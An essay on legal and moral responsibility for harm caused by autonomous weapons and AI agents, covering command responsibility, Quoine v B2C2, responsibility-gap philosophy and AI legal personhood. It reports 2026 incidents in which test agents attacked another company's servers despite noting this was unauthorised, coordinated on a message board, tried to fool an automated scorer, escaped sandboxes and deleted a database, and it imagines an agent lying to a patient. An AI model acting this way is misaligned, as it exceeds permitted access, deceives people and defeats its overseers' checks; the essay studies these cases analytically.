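Article 28 can make a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control, even if he did not order them. He is responsible if he knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to report them for prosecution. Lawyers call this command responsibility or superior responsibility. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so Article 28 reaches further than the rule on ordering.

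Buchan and Tsagourias want to apply command responsibility directly to the relationship between a commander and an autonomous weapon. They argue that soldiers also make their own decisions but still count as subordinates because they act within a system of command and control. An autonomous weapon acts within such a system too, since a commander can give it instructions, monitor it, modify it and withdraw it from the field. The degree of control varies. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, could not communicate with its operators once inside because the site had no internet connection.

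Buchan and Tsagourias then have to explain what happens when the weapon does something other than what the commander ordered. Command responsibility requires effective control, and soldiers ignoring their orders is evidence that the commander lacked it. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that a weapon does not disobey. It "executes the order differently" because it processes information differently, so the commander is still responsible for the act. But they conclude that the commander has no command responsibility for a "rogue" weapon, which acts on its own initiative in pursuit of a goal outside the framework of command.

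Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison between weapons and subordinates. Commanders can redirect or withdraw any weapon, including ones nobody would call a subordinate, but this control differs in kind from control over people. Soldiers have legal duties, and a commander can train them to apply general rules with common sense and deter them with punishment. None of this applies to a weapon. Article 28 also requires commanders to repress crimes and refer them to the authorities, but a commander cannot bring a weapon before a judge.

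The two sides disagree, too, about whether a weapon can commit the crime that the commander is supposed to have failed to prevent. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a wrongful act, such as an attack on a civilian network, is enough. A commander who lets a mentally impaired soldier kill civilians is still responsible, they point out, even if the soldier has an excuse. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has the guilty mind that the crime requires. (Buchan and Tsagourias have a fallback, which is that a weapon may "know" what will happen in the sense the Statute requires. Few other scholars accept it.)

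Spadaro's reading of current law is the better one. Heller, who disagrees with most critics of autonomous weapons, reports that nearly all scholars on both sides of that debate reach the same conclusion as Spadaro. A drawback of Spadaro's reading is that if a weapon's autonomy prevents its human operator from forming the required intent, the operator has committed no crime, so the operator's superior has no crime to answer for either. She accepts this, but argues that after the first unlawful attack both are on notice. A superior who then lets a subordinate keep using the faulty weapon, knowing that war crimes will follow, would be responsible for them, and might have to order the weapon out of service until it is reprogrammed.

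Both sides expect much the same of a commander, who should understand the weapon's limits, restrict where and when it operates, and act on reports that it has gone wrong. But Buchan and Tsagourias's account, unlike Spadaro's, would allow a commander to be convicted for negligently failing to foresee the first disaster, even if no human subordinate did anything criminal. Buchan and Tsagourias's exception for rogue weapons is hard to defend, because the more completely a weapon escapes its commander's control, the safer he is from prosecution. They soften this by saying that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon he cannot control or has not tested. That is a reason to blame him for the deployment, but it doesn't establish command responsibility, which they say requires effective control over the weapon.

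### The defence of superior orders

If programming counted as ordering, a machine might seem entitled to the defence that it was only following orders. Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows people this defence only if they were legally obliged to obey the order, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful.

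Nobody can prosecute a weapon, so the defence is irrelevant to it, but the people who design or operate it might rely on it. A military programmer who writes unlawful targeting rules on a general's instructions has been given an order and, unlike the weapon, could have refused. To use the defence, the programmer would have to satisfy all three conditions.

The defence also does not obviously help a soldier who fires because an AI system recommended the target, since a recommendation is not an order from a superior. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that people may defer heavily to such systems, especially under pressure, but argue that a soldier who can override the machine still has a choice. Courts already treat soldiers whose comrades press them to break the law as having a choice. Grimal and Pollard raise the possibility that an AI system might one day give orders to human combatants.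 At present it would lack the authority to do so unless a human commander had told the soldiers to obey it, in which case the order would be the commander's.

### How much control programmers have

Programmers do their work long before the harm and usually far away from it. Bo argues that they still have control, because they decide how a weapon recognises objects and reacts to changes around it, and these decisions take effect when somebody uses it. On her account, a programmer's control begins with the programming and continues into the use of the weapon, and the same is true for self-driving cars.

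She limits this control in two ways. The programmer must have been able to foresee the risk, and dealing with it must have been part of the programmer's job. A programmer who designs a faulty method for identifying targets may be responsible for the resulting attack, but is probably not responsible if the fault lies in photographs that another company labelled wrongly. The programmer may also not be responsible if an enemy jams the weapon's signals, unless the programmer should have foreseen the interference and protected the weapon against it.

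Systems that learn are harder to judge by this test. Bo describes methods in which programmers specify the behaviour they want and let the system work out how to produce it, sometimes from data it collects while in use. The question is then whether the programmer could have foreseen the specific risk or whether it came from an unforeseeable encounter with the world. Bo assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about such systems for the law to expect them to guard against every failure of this kind. She thinks they may at some point, so the same accident could be judged differently under her test a few years later.

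This kind of control bears on causation, but a conviction also requires a guilty mind. A programmer who deliberately builds a weapon to attack civilians has one. Bo expects that most cases will involve programmers who intended no such thing, and negligence is not enough for a war crime. Ordinary criminal law does punish some negligent killings, so the programmer of a self-driving car is more exposed to prosecution than the programmer of a missile. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat a programmer as a commander only in very exceptional circumstances, where the programmer had fixed how the weapon behaves and the officer in charge relied on that without question. They would not treat manufacturers this way.

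Heller thinks critics exaggerate how often nobody will be guilty. Having many people involved can even help the prosecution, because only one of them needs to have known. He imagines an officer who activates a weapon without realising it cannot tell police uniforms from military ones, while the programmer who tested it knew this. The programmer could be guilty of aiding the crime even though the officer is innocent.

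Sometimes nobody will have known what an autonomous weapon would do, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers it unethical to use weapons for whose decisions nobody can be held responsible. Heller replies that human soldiers also cause harm for which nobody can be held responsible. A bombardier who aims at a military base commits no war crime if an unexpected wind carries some of the bombs into a town. A soldier who fires at an ambulance, honestly believing that it is a tank, also commits no war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. Heller therefore thinks the fair comparison is between how often autonomous weapons will make such errors and how often soldiers do.

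That is a good reply to anyone who thinks every wrongful death in war must have a culprit. It is less reassuring about how many such deaths there could be, because an army may install the same flawed model in thousands of weapons, while a soldier who mistakes an ambulance for a tank makes the mistake once. Heller is also writing about criminal guilt. Even if there is no one to prosecute, the army may still owe the families compensation and have a duty to withdraw the weapon.

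### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known judgment on whose state of mind counts when a program acts comes from a dispute over cryptocurrency. In April 2017 Quoine, which ran an exchange in Singapore, changed some passwords but failed to update all the systems that depended on them. As a result, the program that supplied most of the prices on the exchange stopped working properly. The exchange's software then calculated that some customers trading with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral, and automatically closed their positions by using their bitcoin to buy ether, another cryptocurrency.

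The ether was sold by a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm. The program's price was about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the going rate, and it sold some 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. No human at either company knew about the trades as they happened. Quoine discovered them the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. A mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side knew about it, so the courts had to decide what B2C2 "knew" when only its software was acting. The price of 10 bitcoin came from a line that Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written as a fallback for when the program could not get enough market data. In 2020 a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that what mattered was the programmer's knowledge, from when he wrote the program up to the time of the trades. The majority asked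 whether Boonen had known that anyone who accepted such a price would be doing so by mistake, and whether he had meant to exploit that. It found that he had not, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have recognised a serious error at once.

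The majority's approach suits a fixed rule well. Boonen had typed the number himself, so a court could ask him in the witness box why he did. In the dental case, it could also ask the programmer who wrote the confirmation rule whether they had thought about patients too ill to confirm.

Suppose instead that B2C2 had trained a model to maximise profit, and the model had learned to raise its prices steeply whenever competitors disappeared. Nobody would have written the price of 10 bitcoin or thought about it. A court could ask the engineers what they knew when they chose the training method, but they might truthfully answer that they knew the model would seek profit but not how. The trial judge in *Quoine* stressed that B2C2's program did only what its programmer had told it to do, and he left open how courts should establish knowledge when the computer might be said to have a mind of its own.

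The courts described B2C2's program as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. But a company can also run a trained model deterministically, and its engineers still may not know what it will do. Asking about the programmer's knowledge works when somebody has specified the behaviour, or at least seen it.

For trained agents, the more useful part of the ruling is probably the majority's decision to look beyond the day the program was written. A company that trains an agent may know little about its behavior on the first day but a great deal after three months of test results and complaints, and a court that looked at the whole period could take all of that into account. However, *Quoine* was a contract case about whether a sale was valid, not a criminal case.

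### What OpenAI ordered, reinforced and forbade

OpenAI gave the agents that attacked Hugging Face a real order, so far as an AI system can receive one. Its prompt assigned each agent a specific break-in, and the agents' reasoning shows that they could understand it. OpenAI had trained them to follow such prompts, and they could also decline.

OpenAI had deliberately reinforced persistence and teamwork, and had accidentally reinforced shortcuts. None of this was an order to attack Hugging Face. The rewards were not tied to any target, and nobody at OpenAI wanted the lesson that the model seems to have drawn from them. But they help explain why agents with an impossible task looked for another way to score. If staff had noticed that shortcuts were being rewarded and knowingly left the scoring unchanged, it would be harder for the company to say that nobody wanted the result.

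OpenAI had also forbidden the attack by telling the agents to use only the intended flaw. That prohibition was itself an order, and the agents disobeyed it. Several of them described the attack as unauthorised or out of scope and then continued. One agent's "GO" on the message board had the form of an order, but that agent had no more authority over Hugging Face's servers than Hart's gunman has over the bank's money.

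Command responsibility does not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which did not happen in a war, but the attack is a useful test of Buchan and Tsagourias's categories. They allow for a weapon that carries out its order differently because it processes information differently, and for a rogue weapon that pursues its own goal. The agents fit neither description well. OpenAI had given them the goal of achieving a score, and many had correctly understood that the means they used to pursue it were prohibited. If a soldier did that, we would call it disobedience, which Buchan and Tsagourias say a weapon is not capable of. Their account may still be right about the weapons they had in mind in 2020, but it does not describe an agent that can state a prohibition and then break it.

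None of this makes the agents responsible in place of OpenAI. As Spadaro would point out, they have no legal duties, whatever they wrote about permission. OpenAI can say "we did not order it" to rebut the accusation that it set out to break into Hugging Face, but not the accusation that it was careless. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite he never wanted, and Article 28 is meant to punish commanders for crimes they did not order.

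The prohibition is good evidence that OpenAI did not want its agents to attack anyone else's servers. It is also evidence that the company had thought about agents straying from the intended route, since it would otherwise have had little reason to warn them against it. By early July, some of its staff had already seen agents reach the internet and take control of an internal service. People at OpenAI did not order the attack, but they restarted the tests on 7 July. By Bo's test, they could foresee the risk that agents would break out of another exercise, and preventing it was part of their job.

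## Is anyone to blame for behaviour the designers could not foresee?

Usually somebody is to blame, because most harm by AI agents is of a kind that the people who built or deployed them could have expected, even if the details surprised them. Probably nobody deserves blame for the remaining harms, which no reasonable person could have expected, although several people may still owe the victim an explanation and a remedy. Some philosophers think these cases are serious enough to rule out certain machines, while others deny that such cases exist.

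### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He started from ordinary machines, where the operating manual divides responsibility between the maker and the operator. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. For simple things, common knowledge serves as the manual. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules as it works.

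One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but not what the lift will do on a given afternoon. The lift also learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer for the delay, though it might have to answer for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

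Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a NASA technician steers a Mars rover by radio through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute delay, and the rover falls into a hole, society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will produce more and more such cases.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an airborne weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The weapon has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and rejects each candidate.

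- **The programmer.** If the makers warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway. Even without a warning, a weapon that learns from experience will make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- **The commander.** An officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for the shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts that the same goes for the autonomous weapons of his day. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. At some point it becomes unfair to blame him.
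- **The machine.** Sparrow holds that only something we could punish can be responsible, and that punishment requires suffering, of which he doubts any machine will be capable.

Sparrow also believes that someone must be answerable for deaths in a just war, as the least we owe the enemy. He concludes that deploying autonomous weapons would be unethical. Matthias instead thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so its moral practice and laws will have to change.

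Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew, or could have known, what would happen.
2. For some of what a learning machine does, no human has that control or knowledge.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Some of the resulting harm nevertheless calls for blame.
5. So some harm calls for blame that nobody deserves.

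Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, describes a related mismatch between the human desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it. People who have suffered harm look for a culpable wrongdoer, and many legal and moral philosophers think they are right to. As robots cause more of the harm, people will find nobody to blame. The dental practice's insurer could pay Mrs Lund everything she is owed, and she might still want someone to suffer for her weekend in hospital. That desire would explain why people feel a gap even where compensation works well. It doesn't establish that anyone deserves punishment, since people may also want to punish someone when a tree falls on their car.

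### Foreseeing the kind of harm

According to the handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, people can be to blame for an accident they didn't specifically foresee. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon doesn't know when or where it will go wrong, but he knows or should know that it may kill civilians. The owner of a self-driving car likewise knows or should know that it may hit a cyclist. Whoever goes ahead anyway has accepted the risk and is a fair candidate for blame if the accident happens.

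Both sides compare AI agents to child soldiers. Sparrow argues that commanders do not control the children they send to fight, so nobody is responsible when the children kill civilians. According to the handbook chapter, most people would blame the commander. That verdict is surely more natural, but it doesn't settle much about AI, because arming a child is wrong before anyone fires a shot, whereas giving a useful job to a well-tested agent may be reasonable.

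Matthias had considered a version of this reply in a footnote, in which we know that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He answers that this is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to decide who is responsible for one. That conclusion is hasty, because we often blame people for taking statistical risks. For example, we blame a drunk driver even though he doesn't know that he will hit anybody.

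A better defence of the responsibility gap is that a "kind of harm" can be defined so broadly that it covers everything. A lift can do little harm beyond stranding people, but an agent with an email account, a bank card and internet access can do much of the harm that a person can do from a desk. Its operator may well have foreseen that it could do something bad, but an employer can foresee as much about any stranger they hire. Even the handbook chapter allows for a possible gap where the consequences really are unforeseeable.

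### Delegating the task

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, denies that people must have control and knowledge of what a machine is doing to be responsible for it. Giving up control is part of delegating. When a manager asks an assistant to arrange a meeting, the manager no longer chooses the room, but the choice still reflects on her because she started and authorised the task and the assistant acts in her place. Starting something is not enough to make someone responsible, though, so a person who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder.

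On Porter's account, an AI system has several principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. The user hands over the task, regulators approve the system, and developers set its limits. What the system does is attributable to all of them, meaning it is fair to ask whether they acted well. Her test for blame is separate and strict. Principals are to blame if they were negligent, but also if they ignored moral questions such as who would bear the risk, or if their purpose did not justify imposing that risk.

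In Porter's example, Jacinta's self-driving car is taking her to the supermarket. The trees along the road cast striped shadows, the sensors are slow to detect a small child, and the car hits the child. Jacinta was not obviously careless, but she had exposed other people to the risk for her own convenience.

This seems to condemn too much. People who drive themselves to the supermarket also endanger children for convenience. If one of them hits a child through no fault of their own, few of us would blame them. Porter points out that Jacinta imposed a different kind of risk, because the harm came directly from a machine that perhaps nobody could have stopped. But if the car is safer than Jacinta's own driving, it is hard to see why she deserves more blame for using it.

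Porter's test also leaves some harms with nobody to blame. If everyone took care, weighed the risk fairly and had a good enough purpose, the harm is still attributable to them but they are not blameworthy. She gives good reason to think that people remain responsible, in one sense, for what they delegate. A defender of the gap can accept this and point out that Mrs Lund wants somebody to be responsible in a different sense.

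### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that AI makes many people responsible for the harm it causes. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, a duty to explain and justify oneself to those one has harmed. People are answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they were not at fault.

Kiener uses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would still find the driver callous if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on still applies afterwards. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer avoid hitting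 the child, but the next best response includes facing the parents and answering their questions.

Many people may be answerable for a single harm caused by AI. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has written software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. In patchy fog, the software mistakes a brief gap for clear weather, the car accelerates, and the tyres do not grip well enough to prevent a crash. The crash would not have happened without both Carol's and Dan's choices, and each is answerable for all of it, since one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. Testers, interface designers, regulators and safety consultants may also be answerable. Kiener sees a new difficulty in this, because it is impractical to call everyone to account and arbitrary to pick out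 a few.

One objection is that people can answer for a harm without being to blame for it. Kiener allows that "I did my best, but I failed" can sometimes be answer enough. The child's parents could hear that from forty people and still have nobody to blame. Kiener asks why anyone would need more, once people reliably answer for the harm they cause and face blame if their answers reveal a fault. The retributive impulse that Danaher describes shows that people want more, but not that they need it.

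Another limit of Kiener's account is that it applies only if someone had an obligation to guard against the type of harm that occurred. It therefore might not cover a sufficiently new type of harm, which the handbook chapter does not cover either.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define such a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. They conclude that the definition contradicts itself, because it must be possible to attribute blame that is fitting.

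In practice, they think, people who believe they have found a responsibility gap have usually made one of two mistakes. The first is to look for someone to blame when the event was just an accident. Sparrow's comparison of the machine with a human adult obscures this mistake. A young child would often be a better comparison, and nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when a toddler breaks a window. The second mistake is to overlook someone who is indirectly to blame, as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because they started drinking. Engineers who neglected a safety check are still to blame for the resulting accident, though they may be far removed from it.

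These diagnoses are more persuasive than the proof, which depends on what "fitting" means. A defender of the gap can say without contradiction that the harm only seems to call for blame, or that the victim has a legitimate wish that nobody can satisfy. But a defender who says the first gives up the claim that blame is really called for, and with it much of the reason to find the gap alarming.

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they matter. The handbook chapter suggests that society could do without a culprit, since repairs can prevent the next accident and a funeral can honour the dead. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is. The definition doesn't show how bad the problem is, but he also argues that blame deters people from causing harm, and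 that this deterrent is lost if a machine's autonomy excuses everyone.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to replace the concept of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap. An agent has a control gap if its control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They measure the shortfall by risk. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk, but a careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes need not have one. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people.

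Control gaps can exist before anyone gets hurt, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close them. There are four ways to do so: make the machine a genuine moral agent, let human operators understand it well enough to step in, build in safety barriers, or restrict where people may use it. OpenAI could have closed much of the gap in July with barriers it already had, such as monitoring the agents' chains of thought.

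This is more useful to a designer than an argument about who will be to blame afterwards, but it offers less to a family after an accident in which every designer had done their duty. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would tell the family that it was an accident. A defender of the responsibility gap would reply that machines should not be allowed to have many such accidents. Their remaining disagreement is almost entirely about how much risk is acceptable, rather than about responsibility.

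### Volunteering to take the blame

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose that before an army deploys autonomous robots, a person of high military or political standing should publicly accept responsibility for whatever the robots do, in exchange for the prestige of the office. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Sparrow had said that it would be unfair to punish an officer for things he could not control. Champagne and Tonkens answer that informed consent makes it fair, though they do not recommend using such robots.

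The same thing might work after the harm has happened. Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have argued that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. The main objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now replies that the volunteer was already answerable, along with many others, and that by stepping forward the volunteer permits people to hold him to account, so it is no longer unfair to single him out.

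Consent can create duties. A minister who promised to resign if the robots killed civilians ought to resign if they do. But consent doesn't obviously create guilt, just as a mother who offers to go to prison for her son's theft doesn't become a thief. Champagne and Tonkens admit that assigning responsibility without a causal link resembles scapegoating, and they rely on consent to distinguish their proposal from it. Consent may be enough to justify requiring compensation, resignation or repairs, but it probably isn't enough to make someone deserve punishment.

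It also matters when a company accepts responsibility. Anthropic took on the fixes after its four incidents, when it could already see roughly what it was accepting. Champagne thinks companies will put safety first only if they publicly accept real consequences in advance, because once a machine is on the market they can deny any link to what it does.

### Two versions of Mrs Lund's weekend

Suppose the technology company writes in its test report that on four of 500 simulated days the agent cancelled long appointments without being asked. The practice manager reads this, finds the number reassuring and gives the agent permission to cancel appointments. On Thursday it cancels Mrs Lund's appointment.

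There is no responsibility gap in this case, because the manager knew what might happen and could have prevented it by withholding one permission. Sparrow is partly right that disclosing a limitation shifts responsibility to whoever deploys the machine. The warning makes the manager more blameworthy, but it doesn't excuse the company, which knew about the dangerous behaviour and sold the agent anyway. If the company had not disclosed the report, it would bear most of the blame.

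Suppose instead that the company has tested the agent for months and found no such behaviour. The practice lets it send reminders but not change the calendar. On Thursday the agent writes to Mrs Lund, falsely, that a child in terrible pain needs a dentist on Friday, and asks whether she would give up her appointment. She rings the practice and cancels. In training the agent had picked up a tendency to break up long appointments, and asking her to cancel was the only way left to do it. Nobody has reported an agent inventing a patient before.

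Whether anyone foresaw this kind of harm depends on how we describe it. The practice knew that patients can miss treatment when reminders go wrong, but not that a reminder might contain a lie. Under Porter's test, the harm is attributable to both the company and the practice, but they are probably not to blame for it, since reminders help patients keep their appointments. Under Kiener's test, both owe Mrs Lund an answer if their job included guarding against misleading messages, which it plausibly did. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the harm an accident if the risk had been acceptably low. The owner of the practice could still visit her in hospital, apologise and offer to pay.

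Nobody seems to deserve blame in this version, though Mrs Lund may reasonably be furious about it. But the practice will not have the same excuse if it switches the agent back on next week without changing anything, because it now knows what the agent can do.

### After the incidents of 2026

Matthias wrote about lifts and robot dogs, and Sparrow about weapons that did not yet exist. In 2025, Champagne thought that nobody had yet built a robot that could make its own decisions. He limits the responsibility gap to machines with something like free will, whose particular acts have no causal link to their makers.

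By that standard, the agents of 2026 do not create a responsibility gap. OpenAI's training had rewarded shortcuts before its agents took a much larger one. In Anthropic's reruns, a firm one-sentence prohibition from the operator kept Claude Opus 4.7 from attacking a real company, which suggests that whoever writes the instructions has a good deal of control.

Matthias's version of the gap requires only that the agent be unpredictable, and the evidence for that is more mixed. A loosely stated goal makes an agent harder to predict, as *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* argued, and so does what it reads while working, as the message board at OpenAI showed. But Matthias's lift keeps learning after delivery. If a model's training instead ends before release, its designers can test it thousands of times in the form customers will use.

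Such tests have limits. A single run can mislead, as Anthropic found when its internal research model backed off once but rarely did so in replays. Anthropic also ran these tests after the incidents, when it knew which situations to recreate. A very rare behaviour may never appear in testing but still occur regularly once millions of people use the agent. This is probably the best argument that current systems leave a responsibility gap.

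The incidents make it harder for designers to argue that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. Agents are now publicly known to have broken into companies during tests, deleted a live database and published a personal attack on a volunteer. They have repeatedly gone beyond what anyone asked of them while pursuing a goal they were given. A designer who releases an agent today should expect this kind of behaviour, even without knowing what form it will take. Some OpenAI staff had already seen agents with impossible tasks try to leave the sandbox, so the company should have expected that others might, even if it did not predict an attack on Hugging Face.

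How much the incidents weaken the excuse "I couldn't have foreseen this" depends on who is making it. A dentist can't be expected to follow the literature on cybersecurity tests, and she may not know that an attack on a software company has any bearing on her calendar. The designer does know and can tell her. Courts have their own test of foreseeability, which need not match the moral one.

"Could have known" also covers what a company has in its own files. Anthropic had the transcript of its January incident for months before it discovered what had happened, so it could have found out sooner.

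## Can the agent itself be held responsible?

An AI agent cannot be held legally responsible. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce starts from this premise for physical or economic harm, because English law does not treat AI as a person. The agent probably cannot be held morally responsible either, although the agents of 2026 meet more of the usual conditions for blame than earlier machines did. The legal and moral questions need separate treatment because a legislature can create a legal person whenever it finds one useful, as it does with companies, but cannot make something deserve blame.

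### What an agent would need to deserve blame

Philosophers have proposed several conditions a thing must meet before it makes sense to blame it. It must respond to reasons, which means changing what it does when there is good reason to. It must understand that what it did was wrong and have been able to do otherwise. Some add that it must be able to suffer, or at least to care how others react to what it did. Most of the disagreement about AI concerns this last requirement.

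Current agents respond to reasons up to a point. Chai and Railton list self-regulation by norms among the capacities of more sophisticated agents, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed some of this capacity in Anthropic's reruns, where a firm prohibition stopped it every time. But Claude Mythos 5 obeyed a reminder much less often once the reminder was three turns old, whereas adults don't usually need frequent reminders to obey basic laws.

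Anthropic's replays also bear on whether a model could have done otherwise. The company put the same model back into the same situation many times, which nobody can do with a human. The model attacked in some runs but not in others, so the attack was not inevitable. However, language models generate text partly at random, and a coin that lands heads could have landed tails without being free. Many philosophers think what matters is the ability to act differently when there is good reason to, which again depends on responding to reasons.

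*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsible person is a fitting target for anger, punishment or praise, and that these reactions are pointless if nothing can affect the target. Being affected isn't enough on its own, since a dog feels pain but nobody holds it responsible when its tail knocks over a vase. The chapter calls it absurd to hold today's machines responsible but does not rule out future ones. If a scientist replaced your nerve cells one by one with microchips that did exactly the same job, and you could still feel pain afterwards, then silicon as such would be no obstacle to feeling it. We would still learn little about whether a language model can feel pain, because nobody built it by copying a nervous system.

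### Moral agents without minds

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defend a "mindless morality", in which something can be a moral agent because it does good or evil, even if it has no free will or mental states and bears no responsibility. On this view, people can judge the dental agent's conduct to be bad, and correct it, without settling whether it has feelings or other mental states. But because Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility, their argument gives no reason to blame the agent.

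The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with corporations. Many people think a company can deserve blame for an oil spill beyond the blame its staff deserve. List considers an entity fit to bear responsibility if it can judge what is permissible and act on that judgement, has the information it needs, and controls the choice. None of these conditions requires consciousness, so an AI system could in principle meet them.

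The comparison between AI agents and corporations is weakest when it comes to the effects of blame, because an AI agent has no people inside it. When a court fines a company, its shareholders lose money, its directors may be ashamed, and its staff can rewrite the procedures.

Véliz (2021) holds that moral agency requires the capacity to feel. In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a conscious person that has no experiences, and Véliz considers algorithms a kind of moral zombie. She argues that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt pain. She also argues that something that feels nothing cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons, and its "values" are only items on a ranked list.

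Véliz's argument is stronger for cruelty than for hacking, because understanding that a server belongs to someone else doesn't require having felt pain. She could reply that knowing whose server it is differs from caring about the owner, and the transcripts from 2026 make that distinction hard to dismiss.

### Writing "unauthorized" and going ahead

Several of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was unauthorised or out of scope, and then carried on. Such a note from a human burglar would be damning, because he could not then claim that he didn't know he lacked permission.

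An agent's note shows only that the agent had the relevant information and could classify the act correctly, which is part of understanding that an act is wrong. But an agent can keep track of permissions without understanding why they matter to anyone. The note may also have been little more than a likely continuation of the text, since models learn from human writing in which people stop to say that they shouldn't do something.

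One test is whether such judgements change what agents do. They did so only sometimes. A few agents refused to take part, but the great majority of those active on the board joined in.

H. L. A. Hart distinguished people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct from people who treat it only as a fact about what will happen to them if they break it. He called acceptance the "internal point of view", and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that designers might try to give AI systems something like it. Many of the Hugging Face agents seem to have lacked this point of view. They treated OpenAI's prohibition mainly as a fact about how an automated scorer would judge them, and they tried to fool the scorer.

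We blame a burglar partly because we think he could have cared about the householder. Whether an agent could have cared about Hugging Face is disputed, so its notes don't show whether it deserves blame. They are much stronger evidence against the designer. If a system can recognise that an act is forbidden and write this down, its designer has an obvious point at which to intervene, and OpenAI did not intervene there.

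### What legal personhood would involve

A legal person doesn't have to feel or understand anything. In its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, described legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations. Different legal persons can have different bundles, and temples in India and a river in New Zealand have some form of legal personality.

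To be of use to a victim, a legally responsible agent would need four things:

- assets from which it could pay compensation;
- insurance for harm that exceeds those assets;
- a human representative who could receive court papers and instruct lawyers;
- an entry in a public register, so that victims could find out which agent they had dealt with and who was behind it.

Company law offers a model. Under limited liability, the owners of a company generally risk only the money they have put in. To get limited liability in England, a company must register, disclose its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file annual accounts.

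If the dental agent were on such a register, Mrs Lund could look it up, sue it through its representative and collect from its insurer. She would probably still have to prove that it had done something wrong, and it is unclear what standard the court would use. The Law Commission asks whether a court should compare an AI system with a reasonable human professional, when the system may be better at some things and worse at others.

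### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. A group of experts in AI and other fields replied in an open letter that legal personality for robots was ethically and legally inappropriate. The EU never created the status, and in October 2020 the Parliament took the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

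The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. These laws prevent an agent from becoming a defendant, but they don't determine which human should pay for the harm it does.

The Law Commission raised the question again in July 2025 and called personality for AI a "perhaps radical" option. Its discussion paper mentions that personality could fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and give AI systems an incentive to be safe. The paper also mentions the difficulty of letting AI systems hold assets, and the danger that they would become "liability shields" for their developers. This danger and the encouragement to innovate are the same effect, since separating developers from liability also shields them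 from it.

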